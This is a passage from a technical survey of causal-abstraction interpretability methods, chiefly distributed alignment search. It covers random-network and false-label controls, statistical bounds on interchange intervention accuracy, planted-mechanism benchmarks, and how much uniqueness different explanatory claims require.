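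Geiger and colleagues ran this control on hierarchical equality, using random networks that were right half the time. The input was 16 numbers long, and they varied the width of the hidden layer. In small networks, DAS could not raise the IIA at all. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, the IIA rose, as they had predicted, because a wider layer contains more random structure to search. They conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This conclusion fits the results for small networks but is hard to reconcile with those for wide ones. A control network therefore has to be as wide as the network we want to explain.

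In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues ran boundless DAS on the first layer of a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, which has the same architecture as Alpaca. The IIA ranged from 0 to 69 percent depending on the token, and always giving the more common answer would score 66 percent. Where the IIA was near that baseline, the alignment had only made "yes" or "no" more likely, without distinguishing between them. The IIA also dropped to 0 percent on every robustness check and on a second random network with a different seed. The result on the second network is weaker evidence against the alignment, because separately trained networks don't share the same axes either, so a genuine alignment would probably fail that test too.

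The random rotations tried on the trained Alpaca measure how well an arbitrary subspace does. An untrained network is a different control, which tests how well gradient descent can do when there is no learned mechanism.

We can also randomise a single component. Makelov and colleagues gave one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 random weights and still found a direction with a large effect. Testing a completely untrained GPT-2 might not have revealed this, because the effect relied on the surrounding trained layers to supply the position signal and use the result. So an alignment can pass the whole-network control and still depend on a pathway that is normally inactive.

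### Turning the comparison into a statistical test

A single untrained network may score unusually high or low by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the trained network with many untrained ones. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" regions because it tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

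The paper argues that an explanation of a network is an estimate from limited data, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against alternatives. Let B be the number of untrained networks. After running the same method on each of them, we calculate

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If two of 20 untrained networks match the trained network's IIA, p is 3/21, or 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference. If none match it, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 untrained networks, the lowest possible p is about 0.01.

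The experiments in the paper used probes rather than interventions. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Much of that information is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

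In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance, which fell to about 38 percent after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. The test can therefore detect learned structure as well as reject false findings.

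Applying the test to DAS takes more compute because every untrained network needs its own search, and searching many sites adds to this. With 20 sites, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, and we would need 399 untrained networks to reach it. We can use fewer networks if we record each one's best IIA over all sites and compare only those maxima.

The choice of alternative matters too. The paper's suggestions include partly trained networks, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. For DAS, a random rotation is useful only if the later layers receive the rotated activations. If we undo the rotation before passing the activations to those layers, DAS can learn the rotated subspace and will score as well as before.

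### Training the search on false labels

Another control keeps the trained network but changes the answers. Arora and colleagues took tasks such as predicting "he" or "she" and replaced the two answers with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". They then trained DAS again, this time to find a swap that changed "dog" to "give" where it should have changed "he" to "she". No sensible mechanism in the network connects gender with these words.

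They measured the effect of a swap by the log odds ratio

log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p*(y_s | b, s) / p*(y_b | b, s) ]

where b and s are the base and source inputs, y_b and y_s are their answers, and p and p* are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. If the base's answer starts out ten times as likely as the source's and ends up a quarter as likely, the effect is log 40, or about 3.7. Selectivity is the effect with the real answers minus the effect with the false ones. The table gives averages over the 29 tasks, with a linear probe for comparison.

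| Pythia model | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe effect | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.86 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

In models with 160 million parameters or more, the probe was more selective than DAS. The probe doesn't use the model's output, so changing the answer words adds nothing new that it could exploit. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because of the token-position error in the benchmark's code.

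A high score with false answers is evidence against the claim that the network uses the direction to produce the real answers. It does not show that the variable is absent, because the inputs are still divided into the same two classes and DAS can succeed only if the activations distinguish them. The control therefore tests whether DAS can connect a real distinction to an arbitrary output.

To test whether DAS can also create the distinction itself, we have to assign the inputs to classes at random. No method can then do better than chance on new inputs, so we should look at the IIA on the training pairs. If it is high, the search can memorise those pairs, and we should ignore any training score for the real variable. This matters for the original hierarchical equality results, which are training scores.

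It is better to report both the original score and the control score than to subtract one from the other, because the difference does not measure how much of the effect is genuine. A direction might use the network's own mechanism for the real answers and an unrelated pathway for the false ones. Even a control score of zero does not establish which variable the direction carries, since singular and plural subjects, for example, may also differ in other ways.

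### Changing the seed and the data

The third control is to run the search from several random starting points on the same data, then from a single starting point on new samples of training data. Researchers should report every score and use principal angles to compare the subspaces with each other and with random ones.

If runs on the same data have equally high IIA but their subspaces are no closer to each other than random ones, several alignments pass the test, and there is no particular reason to treat any one of them as the right one. If IIA also differs between runs, some runs may have stopped at a poor solution. If the subspaces vary only when the data change, a larger sample may be enough to make them agree.

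Geiger et al. and Wu et al. reported only the best of three seeds because the starting point affects which local optimum the search finds. That is reasonable for finding the highest score but not for judging uniqueness.

There is little published evidence on whether the subspaces are stable. At the last layer, Tanyel and Ayvaz found nearly identical directions from three seeds, possibly because their loss has a single optimum. Researchers have studied the stability of circuits more thoroughly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original with replacement, and repeated the complete circuit search on each. This imitates the variation we would see if we collected the data again.

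They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. They also recorded how often each circuit's answer differed from the full model's. The circuits varied considerably under nearly every change tested, including new samples, paraphrased prompts and different search settings.

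Part of the variation comes from the model. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge exactly, it differed a great deal from one input to the next. The faster methods that researchers normally use approximate these effects, which adds noise. Applying a cutoff to select edges then exaggerates small differences. If the cutoff is 0.100, an edge that scores 0.101 in one sample and 0.099 in another is included in the circuit for the first sample but not the second.

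*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) showed that scoring edges more accurately removes some of this instability. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves gradually from one input to another, averages how sensitive the output is to an edge along the way, and multiplies that average by the edge's total change. Suppose an edge stays at 0 during the first half, when the sensitivity is 4, and rises to 1 during the second half, when the sensitivity is 0. EAP-IG gives it a score of 2, although the edge never changed while the output was sensitive to it. The paper's method multiplies the sensitivity by the change at each step and gives 0.

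They tested this on four samples of 1,000 inputs per task in four models. With their method, circuits from different samples overlapped as much as or more than they did with EAP-IG, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. So two circuits that differ between samples may come from one poor estimator rather than from two rival mechanisms.

We can't tell from these results how unstable DAS is. A learned subspace can shift slightly without crossing a cutoff, so it may be more stable than a list of edges. But stability alone is weak evidence that the subspace is correct, since every run may find the same wrong one.

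### Testing on a different kind of input

The last control tests the frozen alignment on inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs, for example in sentence pattern, vocabulary or required answer words. It compares IIA on these inputs with the original IIA and with the network's accuracy on them. If the network still does the task but the swaps fail, the alignment does not describe how the network handles the new inputs.

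Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm that checks both price boundaries with new inputs. They put random text before the instruction in one test and asked Alpaca to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" in another. In both tests the model was 84 percent accurate and the best IIA was 0.83, compared with 0.86 originally. Because the best IIA is the highest score over many sites, they also compared the whole pattern of scores across layers and tokens. Its correlation with the original pattern was 0.99 for the added text and 0.87 for the new answer words. With the new answer words, IIA fell mainly in the last layers at the final token, where the model has probably started to represent the answer word.

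The random LLaMA dropped to 0 percent on the same checks, so in this case new inputs clearly separated a learned mechanism from a chance one. Sutter and colleagues got less consistent results. New names exposed false alignments in untrained language models, but a flexible map still worked on new objects in an untrained equality network.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may use different mechanisms for different inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the sentence pattern in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M, and sparse training did not clearly remove this dependence. They conclude that finding a complete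 circuit for a task may not be feasible, because there are practically unlimited ways to phrase it.

That conclusion may be too strong, because they compared edges, and Makou and colleagues had found circuits that looked different but worked under each other's conditions. An alignment that fails on a new sentence pattern may still be right for the old one. We can run a new search on the new pattern. If it succeeds with a different subspace, the network probably stores the variable in more than one way, and we should limit the original claim to the inputs it covers.

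Passing this control does not rule out a normally inactive pathway either. Makelov and colleagues tested their suspicious feed-forward direction on new names and sentence patterns, and it still had a large effect.

### Putting confidence bounds on IIA

All of these comparisons use scores from a limited number of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides bounds for such scores. The first step is to state which inputs and interventions the score is supposed to cover. IIA is then the average of many results that are each 0 or 1, and we can estimate it like any other average. To get within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to test

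n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent swaps, where log is the natural logarithm. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(2/δ) is 3.69. A margin of 0.03 then requires 3.69/0.0018, or 2,050 swaps. If 1,886 of them succeed, the IIA is 0.92 and the interval runs from 0.89 to 0.95. A margin of 0.01 would take 18,445 swaps.

The search for a carry used only 64 swaps, so the margin is 0.17. The better of its two scores was 0.125, but by this bound the true value could be as high as 0.29. Exact intervals for 0-or-1 results are tighter.

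The swaps have to be new and independent. Ten thousand pairs made from the same 100 prompts contain much less information than ten thousand pairs of fresh prompts. The formula also assumes we choose n in advance and test one alignment. If we test 100 sites and want all the intervals to hold at the same time, we can replace δ with δ/100, which raises the number of swaps per site from 2,050 to 4,608.

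Researchers often check the score as they go and stop when it looks good. Asiaee allows for this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability 1 − δ, however often we look. The simplest version divides δ among all possible sample sizes. After 2,050 swaps, its margin is 0.069 instead of 0.03.

A second version is usually much narrower. It tests each possible value of the IIA with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so we reject the value if the gambler gets there. When the results are nearly all the same, rejecting values this way takes little data. Asiaee needed 102 runs to establish that a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered at least 90 percent of the behaviour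 on average, compared with 1,875 using the simpler sequence.

These bounds apply only to the stated mix of interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped units at random in both versions. When each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 98 percent of the time. When the chance was 50 percent, one such compressed network agreed with the original only 56 percent of the time. Likewise, a precise IIA on random pairs may be a poor estimate of IIA on the few pairs that separate two algorithms.

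### Precise scores for rival explanations

A narrow interval means that we have measured one alignment's IIA precisely, but another alignment could still score as well. If two alignments both have a true IIA of 0.95, more data will bring both estimates closer to 0.95. Asiaee makes the same distinction between estimating a quantity and identifying the causal structure behind it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that copies a bit into two nodes, A and B, and outputs A OR B. If we set B to 0, the output is still correct for every input, and the same is true if we set A to 0 instead. So three circuits make no errors on ordinary inputs: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only the third, because A alone and B alone are the same size.

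When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the network's output to 1, which rules out the circuit with only B. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A. Ordinary inputs would not have ruled out these two circuits, however many the researchers tested.

However, interchange interventions do not always show which direction to prefer. In the network with three hidden neurons, we could test each direction on the curve of solutions a million times, and each would have an extremely narrow interval just below 1.

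## Testing the search on networks whose mechanism is known

Testing more pairs of inputs can't show which of several equally good directions a network uses, so one solution is to build the mechanism ourselves. If we store a variable in a chosen part of the network and then run DAS, it may return that part, find nothing that works, or return a different part that scores as well. Because we know where the variable is, we can measure the angle between the planted subspace and the learned one. Méloux and colleagues got complete answers by testing every candidate, which is feasible only in tiny networks. Planting a variable also works in larger ones.

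### Compiling a program into weights

A compiler gives the strongest guarantee about where a network stores a variable. *Tracr* (2023) presents one that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. It gives each of the program's variables its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that a numerical variable gets one dimension, and a variable with a fixed list of values gets one dimension per value. Each step of the program reads from these subspaces and writes to them.

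More than one answer can be correct even when the mechanism is known. A True/False variable occupies two dimensions, with (1, 0) for True and (0, 1) for False. These two points differ only along (1, −1)/√2, so swapping that single direction has the same effect as swapping both dimensions. If DAS returned only that direction, the result would be correct, even though the subspace reserved for the variable has two dimensions.

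Compiled networks also contain dormant and disconnected directions. Tracr reserves a subspace for each variable in every layer, even layers that don't use it. Before the program computes the variable, its subspace is dormant because it is empty but later layers will read it. After the last step that reads the variable, the subspace is disconnected because it still varies with the input but has no further effect. The suspicious direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer combines these two kinds of direction, but whether any such combination passes a test in a compiled network depends on the program.

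Results on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable corresponds to a single neuron, which gives an unrealistic advantage to methods that search only among neurons. Rotating the activation space removes that advantage, but the network is still much simpler than a trained one.

### Training a network to fit a chosen alignment

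Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and others introduced in 2022, fixes the alignment and trains the network's weights, the reverse of DAS. Sutter and colleagues used this method to make networks follow either And-Or-And or And-Or.

The training ensures that the chosen alignment passes, at least on the kinds of input used, but it puts no limit on what the rest of the network does. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate this with a network that computes 3x + 2 using three nodes, only one of which belongs to the planted mechanism. Suppose that this node holds 3x, the other two hold x and −x, and the output adds all three and then 2. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the swaps give:

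| Node we swap | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5 |
| The one holding 3x | 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14 |
| The one holding x | 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 |

Swapping the planted node gives 14, the right answer for an input of 4, so the IIA is perfect. But a node that should be irrelevant can still change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which they call strictness, that applies when swapping a component outside the planted mechanism changes the network's answer.

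They used this stricter training to build a benchmark of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 were trained to implement the algorithm of a compiled Tracr network, and the other was trained to implement a simplified mechanism for indirect object identification. They continued training the 16 networks they studied most closely until, on the validation data, every activation swap within the planted mechanism had the predicted effect and no other swap changed the answer. The benchmark networks' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. When networks were trained without the penalty, components outside the planted mechanism often affected the output.

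The planted mechanism may still be incomplete. The penalty stops the other components from responding to the input, but they can still contribute a constant. Gupta and colleagues found that only the planted components mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but that some others also mattered when they set activations to zero. They say this may mean that the planted circuits are "not entirely true", though many researchers regard setting activations to zero as an unreliable test.

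### Why planting one alignment does not exclude others

Even strict training does not guarantee that the planted neuron is the only direction that passes the DAS test. In the network with three hidden neurons, those neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Suppose we plant x in the third neuron. Swapping that neuron always gives the right output, so the ordinary training loss is at its minimum. Swapping either of the other two does nothing, so the network also satisfies the strictness penalty. Yet a curve of directions passes the DAS test, including (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the planted neuron.

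A finer penalty would detect that direction. If we also swapped arbitrary directions perpendicular to the third neuron, swapping (1, 1, 0)/√2 with a base of 1 and a source of 5 would change the output from 1 to 5, when it should stay at 1. Training would then have to remove either the first neuron's variation or the second neuron's weight. InterpBench doesn't swap arbitrary directions, because it plants mechanisms in whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. As future work, Gupta and colleagues propose planting them in subspaces so that researchers could evaluate DAS.

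No published study appears to have planted a variable in a chosen subspace and then measured how close DAS came to it. In the nearest experiment, Sutter and colleagues showed that a linear map scores higher with the planted algorithm than with its rival, but they did not check whether the map returned the planted neurons. Liu and Chen planted wrong pathways and detected when DAS relied on them, but they did not know exactly where the right one was.

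Anyone who runs the missing experiment will have to interpret cases where the learned subspace has high IIA but lies at a large angle from the planted one. One could repeat the learned swap while holding the planted subspace at its base value. If the output still changed as predicted, the network would have another pathway to the answer, either one that training left in place or a dormant one that the swap activated.

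The planted network can also put a search method at a disadvantage. On InterpBench, edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, did badly at finding the planted circuits. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. DAS also relies on gradients that pass through the network, so if it fails on a planted network, the way the network was built might be part of the reason.

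### A learned replacement that memorised an input

A known mechanism can also expose errors in interpretability tools other than DAS. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies transcoders, which replace a layer of a network with a more readable layer of features. A transcoder learns to predict the original layer's output from that layer's input while keeping few features active at a time.

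The original layer computed the absolute value of each coordinate. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, this is exactly

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On random inputs, the transcoder learned these two features for each coordinate, as it should. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly, in about 5 percent of the data. This input, p, had a 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that added

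p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, with λ and b learned in training.

For example, let λ = 1 and b = 2. When the input is p, p·x is 3, so the feature correctly outputs p. When only the first coordinate is 1, p·x is 1 and the feature stays off. The transcoder can handle p with one active feature where the original mechanism needs three, and training rewards using fewer active features. The original layer does not treat p specially, so the replacement contains a mechanism that the network lacks.

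The difference appears when we change p slightly. If the first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, the correct output begins (0.9, 1, 1). The memorised feature alone would give (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because each of its outputs depends on all three inputs. The Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input, records this difference. Around p, the first three rows and columns are

| | Original layer | Memorised feature |
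|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **Output 2** | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **Output 3** | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. This removed the memorised feature, although some of the other features were slightly wrong. Olah describes the work as preliminary and warns that a transcoder might learn to reduce the penalty without matching the layer's mechanism. A perfect match might not be desirable in a real model, where neurons that represent several features at once blur the Jacobian.

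DAS doesn't train a replacement layer, so it can't add a feature of this kind. A flexible alignment map can do something similar, as when the RevNets memorised names in untrained models.

### Locating variables by optimal transport

Researchers don't know the mechanism of a pretrained language model in advance, so they can instead check whether a different search method finds the same alignment. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than a match with a known mechanism, because the methods may share an assumption or select their results with the same test.

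Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, locate variables without training a rotation. Their method works as follows:

1. Swap each variable in the algorithm on many pairs of inputs, and record how the output changes. This record is the variable's effect signature.
2. Do the same in the network for each candidate site, such as a neuron, a group of directions or a whole layer.
3. Match the signatures by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to distribute a set of weights from the variables over the sites. Matching two similar signatures costs little.
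4. Keep the best-matching sites for each variable, and use separate pairs to choose how many to swap and how strongly.
5. Measure the IIA on new pairs.

For example, suppose a variable's signature on four pairs is (1, 0, −1, 0). A neuron with the signature (0.9, 0, −0.8, 0.1) is at a squared distance of 0.06 from it, while one with (0, 0.7, 0, −0.6) is at 2.85, so most of the variable's weight will go to the first neuron.

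In larger networks, PLOT first chooses a layer and then searches within it. It must also be able to give irrelevant layers almost no weight. When Chang and colleagues made it give every one of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers a share of the weight, it placed one variable at layer 6 in all five runs, and swapping that layer never produced the predicted answer.

The tasks were hierarchical equality, the carries in four-bit addition by a small recurrent network, and multiple-choice questions about colours, answered by Gemma. The sizes and layers below come from one run each, and the scores are averages over several runs. In the last three rows, PLOT searched among principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

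| Variable | PLOT's IIA | DAS's IIA | PLOT's location | DAS's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equality | 0.993 | 0.997 | 6 and 5 neurons | 10 and 4 dimensions |
| Three carries | 0.936 | 0.991 | 1, 2 and 1 dimensions | 2, 8 and 4 dimensions |
| Position of the right option | 0.764 | 0.922 | Layer 17, 141 dimensions | Layer 17, 32 dimensions |
| Letter of the right option | 0.958 | 0.870 | Layer 24, 282 dimensions | Layer 20, 512 dimensions |

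The methods agree best about coarse locations. They placed the carries at the same steps of the recurrent network and the option's position at the same layer of Gemma, layer 17. Two methods that learn which neurons or principal components to swap also chose layer 17 in that run. But PLOT chose layer 19 in two of its five runs, so the agreement is only approximate.

PLOT and DAS select different layers for the option's letter, but both may be right, since the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. When Chang and colleagues ran DAS only at layers that PLOT had selected, its IIA for the letter was 0.869, compared with 0.870 when they searched every layer. A high IIA therefore doesn't single out one layer for this variable.

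The equality result is surprising for a different reason, which is that PLOT reached 0.993 using whole neurons. In the original DAS experiments, methods restricted to whole neurons reached only 0.73 at the layer where DAS was perfect, which seemed to show that the network needed a rotation. The comparison isn't exact, because PLOT could combine neurons from different layers and adjust the strength of the swap, and the new experiment used only 100 different objects. Still, the earlier methods may have failed more because of how they searched among neurons than because of how such networks store equality.

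Chang and colleagues compare the methods' layers, sizes and scores, but they don't report the angles between the subspaces. The result of their method, PLOT, also depends on the candidates it receives. If the candidates were the single neurons in the network with three hidden neurons, PLOT would choose (0, 0, 1), because the third neuron is the only one whose swap matches the algorithm. If we gave it principal components instead, it would choose (1, 0, 1)/√2, the only direction along which the activations vary. Both directions would have an IIA of 1, although they are 45 degrees apart.

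### Learning a subspace from the model's own answers

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes a method much closer to DAS. The method learns a linear subspace, called a carrier, and swaps it using the same formula as DAS. The main difference is that its training targets come from the model's own probabilities. The researcher supplies only a list of possible answers and a rule for how an answer should move from the source to the base, so for a multiple-choice question, the researcher doesn't need an algorithm that works out the correct answer.

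On multiple-choice tasks, the new method's IIA at the best layer was usually within a few points of DAS's. When both methods were trained equally on one Gemma task, DAS scored 91.7 percent and the new method scored 89.0 to 92.0 percent, depending on the version of the loss. The new method did worse than DAS on all six tests that required changing one fact about a city while leaving the others alone. The researchers attribute this to the model's own probabilities, which were often spread over many candidate answers and so made poor targets.

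Two subspaces with similar overall scores can behave differently on some inputs. In the Gemma task, the subspaces found by DAS and one version of the new method differed by only 1.5 points overall. But on the 44 test pairs that separated the position of the right option from its letter, DAS produced, 77.3 percent of the time, the answer that the position variable predicts, compared with 66.7 percent for that version of the new method.

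A more informative comparison changed the answer labels after training. When the source question had digits as labels and the base question had letters, the learned subspaces moved the answer to the right position on 92 to 96 percent of pairs. When the base question had the digits, they succeeded on only 45 to 49 percent, although the model itself answered 95 percent of such questions correctly. DAS and the new method showed the same asymmetry. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar scores alone, because two unrelated subspaces would be less likely to match in both their scores and their failures.

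But both methods use the same kind of swap at the same site and look for a linear subspace. If the network contains a second subspace that passes, either method could return it. The researchers acknowledge that a subspace satisfying their rule "need not be unique", and they did not measure the angle between their subspace and the one DAS found.

### What the MIB benchmark ranks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for locating variables on the same tasks and models. For each variable, an entrant submits a site and a reversible map from the site's activations to features, and specifies which features carry the variable. Mueller and colleagues fix the pairs of inputs, exclude those the model gets wrong, and usually measure IIA. They report the score at the best layer and the average over layers, and keep a private test set so entrants can't tune their methods to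 it.

This is a fair way to test which method produces swaps with the intended effects, but it somewhat favours DAS, because DAS trains its features on the same measure used to rank the methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz found on another benchmark that such training can inflate a method's lead.

A method can rank higher without explaining the network better. For the answer letter in science questions, whole-state patching reached 100 percent at Gemma's best layer and DAS reached 94 percent, but only DAS gives a hypothesis about which directions carry the letter. One variable in the indirect object task is the identity of the repeated name. Changing that name shouldn't change which position the answer comes from, so an intervention that does nothing has an IIA of 100 percent. MIB therefore uses the squared error in the logit difference for this task.

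Results also depend on the scoring rule. Chang and colleagues object that MIB accepts a multiple-choice answer if the expected letter appears anywhere in the model's continuation. They accept it only if the letter is the model's top next token. They also score pairs that change a variable separately from pairs that leave it unchanged.

Better scoring would make the ranking more reliable, but it wouldn't show whether an alignment is identifiable. A ranking compares the best alignment each method found, while identifiability depends on how many other alignments would have passed. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out, DAS users assume that finding one map with a low loss is enough to show that the algorithm describes the network. A method with an IIA of 0.99 may have found one of many equally good subspaces, and a method with 0.90 may have found a slightly inaccurate version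 of the subspace the network uses.

MIB has a planted answer for circuits but not for this part of the benchmark. For circuits, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to perform indirect object identification using known connections, so they could compare how well a method's circuits reproduce a model's behaviour with how well the method finds the planted circuit. In the table, a distance of 0 means the circuits reproduce GPT-2's behaviour perfectly. The recovery score is the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the planted circuit above a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

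| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour | Recovery of the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Approximating the effects with gradients along a path of activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching had the lowest distance on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at finding the planted connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because exact patching is slow, so they used fewer examples for it, and because it tests each connection separately, so it can miss joint effects. The two columns also come from different networks. Still, someone with only the GPT-2 scores would have ranked exact patching first.

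## Deciding how much uniqueness a claim needs

A second alignment with the same score is a problem for some claims about the first but not for others, and researchers often leave unclear which kind of claim they are making. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. The share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

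### One alignment, two possible networks

Suppose an alignment for left equality gets every swap right in a network that does the hierarchical equality task. The obvious explanation is that the network computes left equality and right equality and then compares them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit that solves the task. It has two intermediate variables:

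- D1 is True when x1 equals x2.
- D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step.

The circuit outputs D2 and never reads D1, so it computes left equality but doesn't use it. We can still recover right equality, which is True exactly when D1 and D2 agree. This gives us a reversible map from D1 and D2 to left and right equality, which we can use for interchange interventions.

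| | D1 | D2 | Left equality | Right equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | True | False | True | False |
| Source: A, B, C, C | False | False | False | True |
| Base after copying left equality | False | True | False | False |

The output changes from False to True, as the algorithm predicts, and every other swap works too. But D2 changed only because the map recalculated it when converting back. Swapping D1 alone has no effect. The map isn't a rotation, so DAS would not return it, but a more flexible search could.

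Call the first network the comparing network and the second the direct network. The same alignment supports different claims about each.

### Four claims

The weakest claim is that the algorithm predicts the network's outputs on the kinds of inputs and swaps tested. This is true of both networks, and the existence of rival alignments doesn't affect it. A high IIA on fresh pairs of the same kind, with a confidence interval, is enough to support it.

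A researcher may also claim that the alignment gives control over the output. With the map, we can make either network answer as if the first pair did not match. Rival alignments don't matter here either, as long as the aim is to produce an effect and the swap has no unwanted side effects. They do matter if the aim is to prevent something, because disabling one subspace may achieve nothing if another takes over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching can show that a component is sufficient to change behaviour, but not that it is necessary. To show necessity, we also have to disable the component and check that the behaviour disappears. They also suggest that the required precision depends on the task. Finding the right subspace may be enough to steer a model towards a concept, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the elements inside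 the subspace.

Predicting behaviour on new inputs is harder. Suppose the network learned the task with shapes and now receives arrows that point up or down. If it has a general comparison step and can tell the arrows apart, we expect it to succeed. If the direct network memorised an answer for each combination of shapes, it will probably fail. We only need to choose between rival candidates when their predictions differ. Even if all the known candidates lead to the same prediction about the arrows, one that nobody has found might lead to a different one.

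The best evidence for such a prediction is a test on a sample of the new inputs. Success on other variants of the task also helps. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task. In the price-range task, for example, the currency might change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

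The strongest claim is that the alignment describes how the network computes its answer. Every swap succeeds in both networks, but the claim is true only for the comparing network, not the direct one. Alternative alignments therefore matter unless they differ only in harmless ways, such as the choice of axes inside a subspace. To support the claim, a researcher has to state which algorithms, locations and maps they are considering and have evidence against each incompatible candidate. Here, swapping D1 alone would be enough to show that the claim is false for the direct network.

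### When prediction and control are the only aims

On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to be useful for a purpose such as prediction, control or decision-making. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view as one response to their finding that many explanations fit the same small network. They apply it to the dispute about normally inactive pathways, in which Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues partly by arguing that a DAS direction could still predict and control behaviour. Méloux and colleagues conclude that being clear about the aim resolves the dispute.

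This is only a partial resolution. The suspicious direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer rarely changed the model's answer, so it gave little control. It was also a doubtful description of the mechanism.

Nanda and colleagues recently proposed a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose a proxy task that resembles the real goal and judge methods by their results on it. Joshi and colleagues object that success on the proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. If shapes are the proxy and arrows are the goal, success on shapes doesn't rule out the direct network. So pragmatists who care about new inputs still have a uniqueness problem, but a smaller one, because they can ignore rival explanations that give the same results on the real goal.

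### Why incompatible explanations cannot all be true

The stricter view is that an explanation of a mechanism has to be true of that mechanism. A network cannot both use left equality to reach its answer and ignore it. Méloux and colleagues note that people prefer a single coherent explanation, which may partly explain why researchers expect one. But the comparing and direct networks would contradict each other even if people had no such preference.

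Even strict standards differ in how much they require. Pîslar and colleagues describe a faithful explanation as one that both matches behaviour and reflects the internal decision process. *Mechanistic?* (2024) defines mechanistic interpretability narrowly as discovering causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations, and notes that some researchers demand a complete causal path from input to output. By the last standard, an alignment for left equality at one layer is only part of an explanation.

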